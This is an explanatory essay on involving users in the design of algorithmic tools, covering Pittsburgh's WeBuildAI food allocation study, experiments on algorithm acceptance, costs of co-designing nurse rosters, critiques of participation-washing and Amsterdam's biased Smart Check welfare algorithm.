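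Evaluation is likely to be the hardest part of design to share with users. A listener can judge her own recommendations, but she can't tell from them whether the system treats musicians fairly, because that shows up only in statistics across many recommendation lists. Ekstrand and colleagues say that much of the work of adapting co-design to such systems remains undone, and they expect it to begin with small systems.

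### Sharing out food in Pittsburgh

The 2019 project described in *WeBuildAI* went unusually far in letting people set a program's objective. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Shops and other donors called the charity when they had surplus food, a dispatcher chose an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drove it there. On a busy day, a dispatcher could have more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers made many of these choices based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

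The charity wanted a program to recommend recipients, and somebody had to decide how it should balance distance against need. Sending food to the nearest organisation would save volunteers time, but donors were often in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods might get less.

The researchers recruited 23 participants, counting a married couple who took part together as one. Three were staff of the charity, eight came from recipient organisations, six were volunteers and six came from donors. Fifteen completed every individual session.

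Earlier interviews had asked people what a fair allocation should take into account. From the answers, the researchers chose eight factors that people had mentioned often and that reliable data could measure:

- travel time
- the number of people an organisation served
- the poverty rate in its clients' neighbourhood
- household income there
- access to healthy food there
- the time since its last donation
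- the number of donations it had received recently
- the type of food

In the first session, each participant saw two imaginary organisations at a time and chose which should get a donation. After 40 to 50 such choices, a machine-learning program estimated how much weight the person gave each factor. It assumed that people score an organisation by multiplying each factor by a weight and adding up the results:

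score = (weight 1 × travel time) + (weight 2 × poverty rate) + ...

For example, a volunteer might subtract two points for every minute of driving and add one for every percentage point of poverty. An organisation 10 minutes away with 15% poverty would score −5, and one 20 minutes away with 40% poverty would score 0, so she would send the food to the second. People are less consistent than this, so the program added a random error to each score and looked for the weights that best fitted the person's choices. The researchers also tried more complicated models, including neural networks, but this simple one predicted people's answers best and was the easiest to explain.

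In the second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor, then tested them on a few new pairs. One volunteer realised that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 questions so that the program could learn their revised views.

Participants then saw graphs of both models and the cases where the models disagreed, without being told which model was which. Ten of the fifteen chose the model the program had learned, and five chose their own rules. One man later said he trusted his rules because he had reasoned them out, although they matched 76% of his answers on new pairs and the learned model matched 90%.

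How the researchers asked the question could change the answer. One member of the charity's staff gave priority to income and poverty when she wrote rules, but when she compared pairs, she thought about the day's work and favoured short trips. She eventually chose the learned model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. A nurse might likewise give fairness the most points on paper but keep choosing rosters that protected weekends. Neither answer is obviously the true one, so it makes sense to use both methods and let people think about the difference, as Lee and colleagues did.

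### Counting the votes

When a donation came in, every participant's model ranked all the organisations that could take it. The program then combined the rankings with the Borda count, a voting method that uses the whole of each ranking. With *m* organisations to choose from, a ranking gives *m* − 1 points to the first, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero for the last. Three models ranking three organisations might vote like this:

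| Ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B > C > A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B > A > C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 1 |

B comes first with 5 points, followed by A with 3 and C with 1.

The votes in Pittsburgh were weighted by group. All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role, and the researchers averaged the shares participants suggested. The staff got 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Nearly everyone gave the most to the staff, who ran the operation and knew it best. Donors gave themselves little, because their part ended when the food left the building.

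Each group divided its votes evenly among its members. When all 23 models voted, each staff member's model had about 15 votes out of 100, each recipient organisation's had 3, each volunteer's had slightly more than 3 and each donor's had slightly fewer than 2. Together, the charity's staff were close to a majority. The other groups had agreed to this, and the staff could still lose even if their models all voted the same way.

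With unequal weights, removing a losing option can change the winner of a Borda count. If the first ranking in the table counts two and a half times, A has 6 points, B has 6.5 and C has 1, so B still wins. C had no chance of getting the food, but if it is closed that day, only A and B remain and A wins by 2.5 to 2. Other voting methods also have drawbacks, so this is no reason to reject the Borda count, but the choice of method can affect who gets the food.

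The program showed its top twelve organisations to a dispatcher, who made the final decision. For each one, the screen highlighted what stood out, such as a very high poverty rate, and showed the Borda score and each group's average ranking. Participants liked having a person in charge, and one staff member pointed out that a computer would never know who loved peaches and baked pies with them.

### Shorter trips and poorer neighbourhoods

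Lee and colleagues tested the program on five months of past donations, 1,760 in all, and compared its choices with the ones the dispatchers had made.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income where the food went | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
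| Inequality between organisations (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |

The program sent food to needier places and still shortened the typical trip. The dispatchers' choices, like program C in the roster example, had left room to improve both measures at once, because busy dispatchers relied on memory and tended to remember the organisations they had used recently. Once such easy gains were gone, sending food to needier places would probably mean longer trips again, and the participants' weights would matter more.

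The test can't show how much of the improvement came from participation. Random choice spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so an even spread can be achieved without consulting anyone. The greater share for poor areas did depend on the weights, but the researchers compared the program only with dispatchers and random choice. A competent developer working alone with the same eight factors might have done as well. The simulation was also easier than real life, because it checked that an organisation was open and accepted that type of food but did not have to find a volunteer willing to drive there.

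Building the models showed participants where their priorities differed, which an outside expert could not have done as easily. Staff discovered that they disagreed with one another, for example over whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, but found that some gave equal weight to need. Participants generally said they trusted the program and thought it fair. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, the factors she cared about most.

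### What the researchers decided

Participants in Pittsburgh controlled the weights, which few users of any program do. Lee and colleagues made most of the other choices, often for good reasons.

The researchers chose the eight factors and left out some that people had mentioned, such as how quickly an organisation could hand out food. They also left out addresses and types of organisation, because these might hint at clients' race, sex or age and lead to biased answers. They measured need by neighbourhood, so a pantry serving poor people in a wealthy area would look less needy than it was. They assumed that each factor adds to or subtracts from a score, and they chose the Borda count because it is simple and copes well with imperfect estimates of what people want. When they asked participants about alternatives to the Borda count, three had difficulty thinking of any.

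The researchers also decided who would take part. They invited people through the charity's contact list and accepted those who replied, with some effort to include different kinds of organisation. All but one of the participants were white. The people who ate the food had no models. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the charity worked and that, for privacy reasons, the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The staff's opinions were probably better than nothing, but a pantry manager may care about convenient delivery times while a client cares about getting food she can cook.

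The method also didn't deal with people who might try to cheat. Couriers learned to trick their app, and a recipient organisation could similarly choose answers that favoured organisations like itself. Lee and colleagues think this would hardly be worth the effort, because one model has a small effect on many unpredictable decisions, but they had not yet tested that in real use.

### Projects from 2025 and 2026

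Some recent projects let people influence a model by supplying examples instead of weights. Elmqvist and colleagues describe one in Danish high schools, where literature teachers worked with researchers to develop teaching tools. Pupils label the feeling expressed in sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, use the labels to train a language model, test it and revise their work. The project combines labels from several classes to train stronger models, which the classes can then use. Pupils have to agree on what a sentence means before they can use it to train the model, so the technical work is also a literature lesson. The project takes time that schools rarely have, and the group of teachers had not yet grown beyond the pilot school.

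Wikipedia editors influenced how much of their work Wikinsert would automate. The tool highlights sentences in an article that are relevant to another subject, so that an editor can consider adding a link or some text, but it never makes the edit itself. The researchers could have automated more, but after discussions with editors they chose to leave the decisions to people. Editors also helped define what a good suggestion was. Only five editors took part in the first evaluation, and Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, so it is unclear whether their standards would suit other editions.

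People can also examine a tool that is already in use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The program applies legal rules that people wrote into it and does not learn from data. The city describes it in a public register of its algorithms. Eight people, drawn from the city's staff, civil society groups and the municipal ombudsmen who handle complaints, tried to map how the program works and who can correct it.

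With the group's help, the researchers found hazards they could not have seen from the register alone, such as the program getting worse over time or people being unable to contest a wrongful refusal. The group included no benefit claimants and none of the program's developers. de Troya and colleagues argue that ombudsmen and civil society groups can act for claimants, who may know that something has gone wrong but lack the legal or technical knowledge to prove it. This seems reasonable for a safety review, though it gives claimants no direct say over the rules.

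### Where people take part

Mushkani gathered public records of 131 projects into an online atlas and presented it in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The atlas lists the stages at which people took part, and a project can appear under more than one.

| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
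| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

In these records, people most often help decide what a tool is for, oversee it or judge how well it works. They seldom help build the model, perhaps partly because much of that work is technical and of little interest to most users. But Pittsburgh's participants had their greatest influence during model building, when they set the weights. A group that only defines the problem has to trust developers to turn "a fair roster" into numbers.

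Mushkani warns against reading the atlas as a census. The searches were mainly in English and German and found only projects with public documents. This makes small local groups harder to find than organisations that have to publish reports or employ people to publicise their work. The United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the 131 projects. Sorting the projects also required judgement, and the atlas marks 24 as doubtful enough to need review. So the 85 projects in the first row don't show that 65% of all participatory AI projects involve people in defining the problem.

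*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), a smaller review of 37 projects, found instead that most participation took place when developers were building datasets, or once the system was in use and needed monitoring. The difference may come largely from what each review counted. Kim and colleagues included projects in which people took part by labelling data, whereas Mushkani required a documented way to influence decisions. Someone who labels thousands of pictures to a company's instructions helps make a model without deciding anything about it, and critics would call it participation-washing to present this work as a say in the design.

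Researchers usually recruited the participants in those 37 projects, and they often chose a tool's future users or the people who created its data. Some left out groups that were hard to reach or less directly connected to the system. For example, one project on a tool for healthcare workers did not recruit patients.

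## Are tools designed with users better, and what does it cost?

A fair test of co-design needs two versions of the same tool. A hospital group with 40 wards could have one team build a rostering program with nurses and another build one from interviews and old rosters, on the same budget. It would then assign each program to 20 wards at random and compare the results after a year. The assignment has to be random because wards that volunteer for co-design probably already get on well with their managers. None of the studies here, including the Pittsburgh food project, made this comparison with an AI tool in real use.

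The hospital group would also have to decide what counts as better. Performance is how well the program does its job, for example by filling shifts cheaply with few late changes. Acceptance, the subject of most of the research, is whether staff are willing to use the program and follow it. Fairness is how the program divides good and bad shifts among staff, which can differ from how fair they feel the division is. A program can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, nurses may accept a roster that exhausts them or reject one that would have suited them.

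### Three German factories

The experiment closest to this question took place in three German manufacturing firms. Milanez (2025) studied software that does part of a manager's job, such as allocating shifts, timing work or ranking staff. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that researches economic policy, published the results in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*.

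The management system was a simulation in which changing the features affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. The participants were workers, managers and representatives of works councils, which are elected bodies of employees with legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, joint decision. According to NRAT (2025), Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, participants used the simulation to explore different design features, then discussed them as a group and tried to agree on which ones the system should have. A similar exercise on a ward might show nurses and managers programs A and B side by side and let them look for something in between.

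Milanez found that such consultations can lead participants to agree on a design they expect to keep the productivity gains and improve jobs. Their judgement deserves some weight, since managers know a good deal about productivity and workers about their own jobs. But they were predicting the effects of a system that nobody had yet worked under, and people are not always good at predicting how they will use a tool.

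People who summarise the experiment can easily miss this distinction. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue for collective bargaining over such software, and the article's key points include the claim that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". That would be a finding about factories running the agreed system, and getting it would require installing both that system and whatever the managers would have chosen alone.

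Even so, both sides in the German firms could find a design they liked, so some choices about management software may involve less conflict than Sweden's DEMOS researchers expected. It is hard to say how many, because works councils give German managers a reason to compromise that managers elsewhere may lack. Milanez calls for further tests with more participants, industries and countries.

### A little control over a forecast

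Psychologists have run more tightly controlled experiments on the narrower question of whether people rely more on an algorithm if they can change its answers. Earlier work had found that people tend to abandon an algorithm once they learn it makes mistakes, even when they know a person would make larger ones. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had 288 people in a university laboratory predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale of percentiles. Participants had nine facts about each student and could use a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned up to $5 for accuracy, and someone who was wrong by as much as the model usually was would have earned $2. The researchers assigned each person to one of four conditions:

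- use the model's forecasts exactly as they were, or not at all
- use the model, with the option to move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles
- use the model, with the option to overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts
- see every forecast and use it as much or as little as they liked

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, and they predicted better as a result. In a second study, how much they could change the forecasts made little difference. In a third, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model was better at forecasting than they were. Limiting their adjustments led to better forecasts in the long run.

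The experiment is good evidence about acceptance, because the groups differed only in the control they had and people had money at stake. It is much weaker evidence for co-design, because analysts had built the model without the participants, who could alter only its output. Predictions also improved because people relied more on the experts' model and less on their own guesses. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people who adjust an algorithm's forecasts often make them worse. Someone who thinks efficiency is enough could therefore conclude, unlike Feenberg, that experts should design the tool and let users make only small adjustments to its output.

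On a ward, the equivalent of the dial might be a right to swap two shifts a month. Nurses would probably like the program better for it, and the swaps themselves would be useful. But if a small amount of control wins as much acceptance as a large amount, an employer who wants only acceptance has no reason to offer more. The researchers could also tell whether an adjustment had helped, because a test score has a correct answer. A nurse who moves a night shift may be correcting the program's mistake, or she may want something different from what its designers wanted.

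Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment that came closer to co-design, with a Japanese company that runs drinks vending machines. An algorithm advised workers on which drinks to stock to raise revenue. On average, workers were reluctant to follow the advice, even though they had an incentive to increase sales. The main reason they gave was the extra work it would have caused. They became more willing once the algorithm used their own sales forecasts.

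Here the workers influenced the advice before it reached them, rather than correcting it afterwards. Their complaint about extra work is at least as useful as the main result. An algorithm that counts revenue but not the labour of changing the stock will keep recommending changes that look profitable only because it ignores that labour. A few conversations with the workers might have revealed this before anyone wrote the program, though a day spent watching them might have revealed it too. The workers were more willing to follow the advice, but that doesn't show that the company sold more drinks.

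### What managers knew in Peru

Both of those experiments predate today's AI tools, but a recent field experiment also measured performance directly. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts handle cases against suspected offenders. Some analysts, chosen at random, received case lists from a manager, and the others received lists from an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm cut the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points.

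The managers had been using their discretion to match cases, presumably to the analysts best able to handle them. This supports the argument that people who do a job know things that a program's designers miss. The experiment did not include a co-designed algorithm, so it doesn't show that one would have done better. The people with the useful knowledge were also managers, so the result doesn't show that the analysts who worked through the lists knew something the designers had missed.

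In the same experiment, Ferreira and Cermeño León tested a much simpler change. They put suggested completion dates on randomly chosen cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 points. Adding a date costs almost nothing and requires no workshops, so an organisation that only wants better performance should try improvements like this before it pays for a long design process.

Algorithms sometimes work well even when their users had no say in them. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment by Bing Bai and colleagues in a retail distribution warehouse. When the researchers led workers to believe that an algorithm had set their workload, productivity rose by an average of 17.9%. Perhaps the workers thought a machine was less likely than a supervisor to have favourites. That would be a reason to keep supervisors from playing favourites, but the productivity gain is little evidence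 of whether the workload was healthy.

Employers can also get people to use a tool by insisting on it. In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao, Hu and colleagues studied bookings that staff could make by hand or with an algorithm, and concluded that forced intervention helped adoption. So participation is one of several ways to win acceptance, and some of the others are cheaper. Acceptance also matters less when the tool is bad. If nurses ignore a program that schedules them for eleven nights in a row, their resistance protects them and their patients.

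### Eighty-two studies of office systems

Researchers have studied user participation in ordinary business software for much longer than in AI. In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, Jun He and William King (2008) pooled the results of 82 studies in a meta-analysis. They describe participation as "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". It benefited people's attitudes and behaviour more than productivity, and they suggest that much of the effect on attitudes may come from academics' and consultants' emphasis on participation. The effect on attitudes was similar to that in an earlier meta-analysis of participation in management generally, but the effect on productivity was smaller.

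They advise designing participation around its purpose. Users should come to feel that the system matters to them if the project needs acceptance, and should supply developers with knowledge of the work if it needs productivity. On a ward, three experienced nurses going through old rosters with a developer might supply most of the knowledge, but they could hardly make the other 27 nurses feel that the program was theirs.

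A later review appears much more favorable to user involvement. In *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?*, Abelein, Sharp and Paech (2013) drew on 86 studies and counted 133 links between user participation or involvement and some measure of success, of which 123 (92%) were positive. They advise software projects to involve users as much as possible in every phase.

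The count supports a weaker claim, because Abelein and colleagues included only statistically significant correlations and so left out studies that found no clear effect. Suppose researchers run 100 studies of a kind of participation that makes no difference. At the usual threshold, about five will find a significant correlation by chance, and the other 95 will be left out of the count. Chance alone would produce roughly as many negative correlations as positive ones, so the 92% figure does suggest that the effect is usually positive when it is large enough to detect. But it doesn't show how often participation has no noticeable effect.

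Fifty-eight of the 133 links also concern "human aspects" rather than taking part, mostly how important and personally relevant a system felt to its users. Satisfaction was by far the most common measure of success, used in 50 studies, compared with 17 for system quality. Unsurprisingly, people who care about a system and feel involved in it are also more satisfied with it, and a good system may have made them feel that way.

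### Do firms that consult their workers do better?

Surveys of AI at work have the same difficulty with cause and effect. In early 2022 the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which presents the main findings, reports that training and consultation were both associated with better outcomes for workers. A 2025 OECD slide listing actions that would help more people benefit from AI put this more simply, stating that outcomes for workers "are better when they are consulted".

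The slide describes the survey accurately, but readers will naturally take it to mean that consultation caused the improvement. The same pattern could arise even if consultation had no effect. Suppose there are 100 well-run firms, where 70% of workers are happy with a new AI tool, and 100 badly run firms, where 40% are. Eighty of the well-run firms consult their workers, but only 20 of the badly run ones do.

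| | Well-run firms | Badly run firms | Workers happy with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that consult | 80 | 20 | 64% |
| Firms that don't | 20 | 80 | 46% |

If the firms are all the same size, a survey would find a gap of 18 percentage points between workers in firms that consult and those in firms that don't. Yet a badly run firm that started to consult would gain nothing. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing firms that are alike in size, industry and pay, but good management is hard to measure. If firms consult mainly about tools that their staff are likely to hate, the survey will instead make consultation look less useful than it is.

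The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with over 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers in 13 countries. A larger sample measures a gap more precisely but can't show what causes it, because a survey of every firm in the table above would still find an 18-point gap.

A separate OECD survey asked more than 6,000 managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, almost two-thirds of firms consult workers or their representatives about such tools. The OECD recommends consultation to ease adoption and protect workers, but says researchers still need to measure how well this and other safeguards work. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the software had at least one concern about it, such as not knowing who is accountable for a wrong decision. The problems that consultation is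 supposed to prevent are therefore still common, though they might be worse without it.

*Do works councils raise or lower firm productivity?*, an evidence review from IZA World of Labor, finds that works councils can raise a firm's productivity, but only under specific conditions.

### Pricing a co-designed roster

Studies of participation seldom report what it cost. The closest to a general figure comes from Abelein and colleagues, who looked at how user participation correlated with finishing projects on time and within budget. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlations ranged from −0.47 in one study, where more participation went with considerably worse control of time and money, to 0.51 in another, where it went with considerably better control.

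Involving users could raise or lower the cost of a tool. Meetings take time, and users who see a prototype ask for changes. But users can also stop developers from building an expensive feature that nobody wants, and a requirement is much cheaper to correct on paper than in a finished program.

Suppose a hospital has nurses help design a program for one ward. It releases 12 nurses for six four-hour meetings and pays other nurses £30 an hour to cover for them. Developers spend 30 extra days on the project. The program arrives three months late, and each month of delay loses £3,000 in savings.

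| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' time | 12 × 6 × 4 hours × £30 | £8,640 |
| Developers' time | 30 days × £400 | £12,000 |
| Delay | 3 months × £3,000 | £9,000 |
| Total | | £29,640 |

If the ward keeps the program for three years, co-design costs about £823 a month. If each late change costs £33, the price at which programs A and B broke even, co-design pays for itself if the resulting program causes 25 fewer late changes a month than a conventional one that costs the same to run. At £10 a change, it would have to avoid more than 80. These sums leave out any value nurses place on having a say, as well as resignations, which could easily matter more than late changes.

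Most of the costs are fixed, so the cost per ward falls as more wards use the program. If ten wards shared it and the total cost stayed the same, each would pay about £82 a month and could cover this by avoiding two or three late changes at £33 each. But the nurses on nine of those wards would be using a program that other people had helped to design.

Staff acceptance also has financial value. The OECD found that high cost was the main reason firms had not adopted management software in every country surveyed. Staff resistance came second in France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain, while American managers more often mentioned a lack of skills. It might be reasonable to spend £29,640 to avoid buying an expensive program that staff refuse to use.

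### Requests that conflict

Designing a tool with its users can create problems in the design itself. Suppose half the nurses on a ward want long runs of shifts followed by long breaks, and the other half want short runs and short breaks. If the group settles on medium runs for everyone, no one gets the schedule they wanted. A better program would let each nurse choose a pattern, but that makes a workable roster harder to find, especially if most of the long breaks fall in August.

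Extra rules cause a similar problem. Each one may be reasonable and please the nurse who asked for it, but every fixed rule removes some possible rosters, and after enough meetings there may be none left. A setting for breaking fixed rules, like the one in Yamanashi, would avoid this, but somebody would then have to decide whose rule to break, and the nurses may have thought the meetings had already settled that.

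More user participation can also make a tool perform worse when users are wrong about the facts. Nurses may believe, for example, that they can work safely in the twelfth hour of a shift, which is another reason to leave shift lengths to outside rules.

The research gives little evidence that tools designed with users are fairer. Lee and colleagues' experiment on dividing goods measured only how fair the process seemed, and in Pittsburgh random choice spread the food more evenly than the co-designed program did. A hospital could write a fair division of night shifts into the program's objective without holding any meetings, as long as it already knew what its nurses meant by fair.

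Taking part is also harder for some people than for others. In Pittsburgh, several participants did not complete all their sessions. On a ward, a nurse with small children will find it harder to stay for a four-hour meeting than a colleague without them, and paying for her time won't fully solve this. If the hospital ignores what the nurses decided, it will have spent £8,640 on their time and given them a good reason not to take part again.

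## When does taking part give people real influence?

Critics use the term participation-washing for presenting a project as participatory when the people consulted could not change its decisions. For example, a hospital might tell visitors that nurses helped design its rostering program, even though it ignored their advice. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn that AI developers could adopt this practice from other fields. In international development, they write, powerful agencies have claimed the support of local communities after manufacturing their consent. Some cities require a workshop before they approve a building project, but the experts who run it may ignore what residents say.

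### Work without a say

Sloane and colleagues also point out that AI already depends on millions of people who have no say in it. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures that laid the foundations for modern image recognition, used photographs that people had put online. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, added the labels. People who sort photos to prove to a website that they are human may also be helping to train a model. Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who agree. That would make the exchange fairer, but it wouldn't give anyone influence over the design.

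People can also lose influence after a project they ran themselves. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People*, call this co-option and trace an early form of it to British colonial rule in Africa, which worked through local chiefs and so made Africans appear to take part in their own government. Their modern example is Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries who work on machine translation for African languages. Members voted on meeting agendas, collected the language data and judged the translations. But a company with more computing power could take what they had shared, build a product and keep the profit.

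In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition. They kept the recordings from companies and insisted that any technology built with them directly and primarily benefit Māori people. They could refuse companies access because they held the recordings. A hospital already holds its nurses' work records, so the nurses can't refuse in the same way unless a law or a contract lets them.

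### What developers hand over

Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers about AI projects that used participatory methods. Every project let people influence the interface, for example how the program explained its answers. Only eight let them help decide the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them influence the model, such as its objective or the facts it used. Fewer than a quarter of the projects went back to the same people more than once.

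None of the 80 let participants rule out AI. This figure probably understates how often participants can reject AI in practice, because Delgado and colleagues included only papers that described the design of an AI system. If a group of nurses had rejected a program at the first meeting, there would have been no system to write about. The selection of papers is less likely to explain the low figures for purpose and objective.

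Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Many had wanted to hand over more power but lacked the time or money, or worked for managers who had already set the targets. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. That may well be true if the two hours improve the interface and everyone knows they are discussing only the interface. But it could be worse than nothing if the hospital later cites the meeting as proof that nurses agreed to the program.

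Co-design can also make AI look inevitable. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, borrows from the writer Mark Fisher, who used "capitalist realism" for the belief that there is no alternative to capitalism. Gautam thinks people now feel the same about AI, and that helping to design an AI system strengthens this feeling even when the designers are critical of other systems. He cites a Danish study in which clinicians had to record patient data in a new way to suit an AI system, although their existing records were good enough for their own purposes. He wants designers to explore solutions without AI as well as with it.

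On a ward, an alternative to AI might be posting the roster two weeks earlier. Gautam accepts that people who consider the alternatives may still choose AI, and may understand it better as a result. But he also wants co-design to resist AI. This could bias a meeting against it, because an organiser who hopes nurses will reject the program has already partly made the decision for them.

### Who gets an invitation

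Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. The five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed all relied heavily on personal contacts to find people. Approaching strangers often failed. One interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local charities without starting a collaboration. Another regretted leaving out a group, but said the formalities for including them could have added years to the study.

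There are good reasons to go through a charity or an advocacy group. It already knows the people concerned, and they may distrust a university that has treated their community badly. The drawback is that an organiser who invites friendly groups is less likely to hear that the project should stop. One interviewee said that researchers who stay too close to home end up talking to "the same people with the same interests". (Kim and colleagues found their own interviewees among researchers they already knew, and they acknowledge that this affected the selection. They did not interview any of the communities.)

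Three of the five said that charities and other partners had stopped using the algorithms built for them, often because the researchers had moved on or the partner had changed how it collected data. People who spend months influencing an algorithm get little from it if it is no longer used once the grant ends.

### Three questions to ask

These criticisms suggest a short test for any project that claims to be participatory:

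- Could the participants change the objective?
- Could they stop the project?
- Could they see what became of their advice?

A group that can't change a project's objective may spend all its time on buttons and colours, and one that can't stop the project has little bargaining power, because the developers lose nothing by disappointing it. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) covers both points in its reading of Sloane and colleagues, whose ideal is a long-term relationship in which communities help decide whether a model should exist as well as how to build it. Showing people what happened to their advice takes much less work. A hospital could give nurses a list of every request, the decision on it and the reason. Without such a list, they may not know whether their requests were ignored.

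The Pittsburgh food project does well on the first question because participants set the weights. The nurses in Yamanashi had no power to stop their hospital's program, but their complaints led to new rules. So a project can give people real influence and still do badly on this test, which measures whether they could count on having that influence. A good result also means little if the hospital picked only nurses who already agreed with it.

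### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to flag welfare applications for closer review. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the full account of a joint investigation into the program by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

The city had reason to be careful, because Dutch authorities had used an algorithm that helped them wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefits fraud. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Even a routine check is unpleasant, because investigators can demand bank records and visit an applicant's home unannounced. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was partly meant to help applicants, since the city hoped it would send fewer people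 to investigators and find a larger share of cases with real errors.

The program learned from 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender and nationality, and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow fairly easily.

City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who speak for them. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council distrusted the idea from the start and wanted to know whether the program would help or harm recipients. Its criticism led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age. Two more meetings failed to persuade the members. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens'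 fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council considered the program disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued with it.

#### Which kind of fairness

City officials also had to decide what a fair program would be. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes these results for the first version, before the city tried to correct it:

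| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the program flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row makes the program look unfair to foreigners, who were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. The third makes it look unfair to Dutch citizens, because flags against them were more often mistaken. If one group has more applications worth investigating, generally no adjustment can make all of these rows equal. The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

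This was a reasonable choice, but it was a value judgment, like deciding how much a nurse's cancelled evening matters. The people who would bear that burden had at least as good a claim to make it as the officials did. They might also have objected that the city corrected the program only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

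The data scientists made the correction by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave cases in which investigators had found errors less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. For cases without errors, they did the reverse. In tests, the gap between the groups almost vanished. The city's own tests also suggested that the program was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

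#### The pilot

The improvement did not last when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in 2023. The system was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants. It also referred more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed it.

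Lighthouse Reports can explain part of this. More than half of the cases used for training had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the program learned to flag too many. Raising the score needed to flag someone would have easily fixed that, but the new bias was harder to explain.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

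#### How the Participation Council fared

The council changed which facts the program used but couldn't change its purpose. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't build a similar algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Van der Vliet and other advocates had more urgent complaints that could be addressed without an algorithm, such as recipients having to document every change in their lives that might affect their benefits.

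The council also could not stop the project, which continued for another 20 months. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, officials ended it as political pressure mounted, so the council's objections may have contributed indirectly. But Groot Wassink's reason for ending it was the pilot's poor results.

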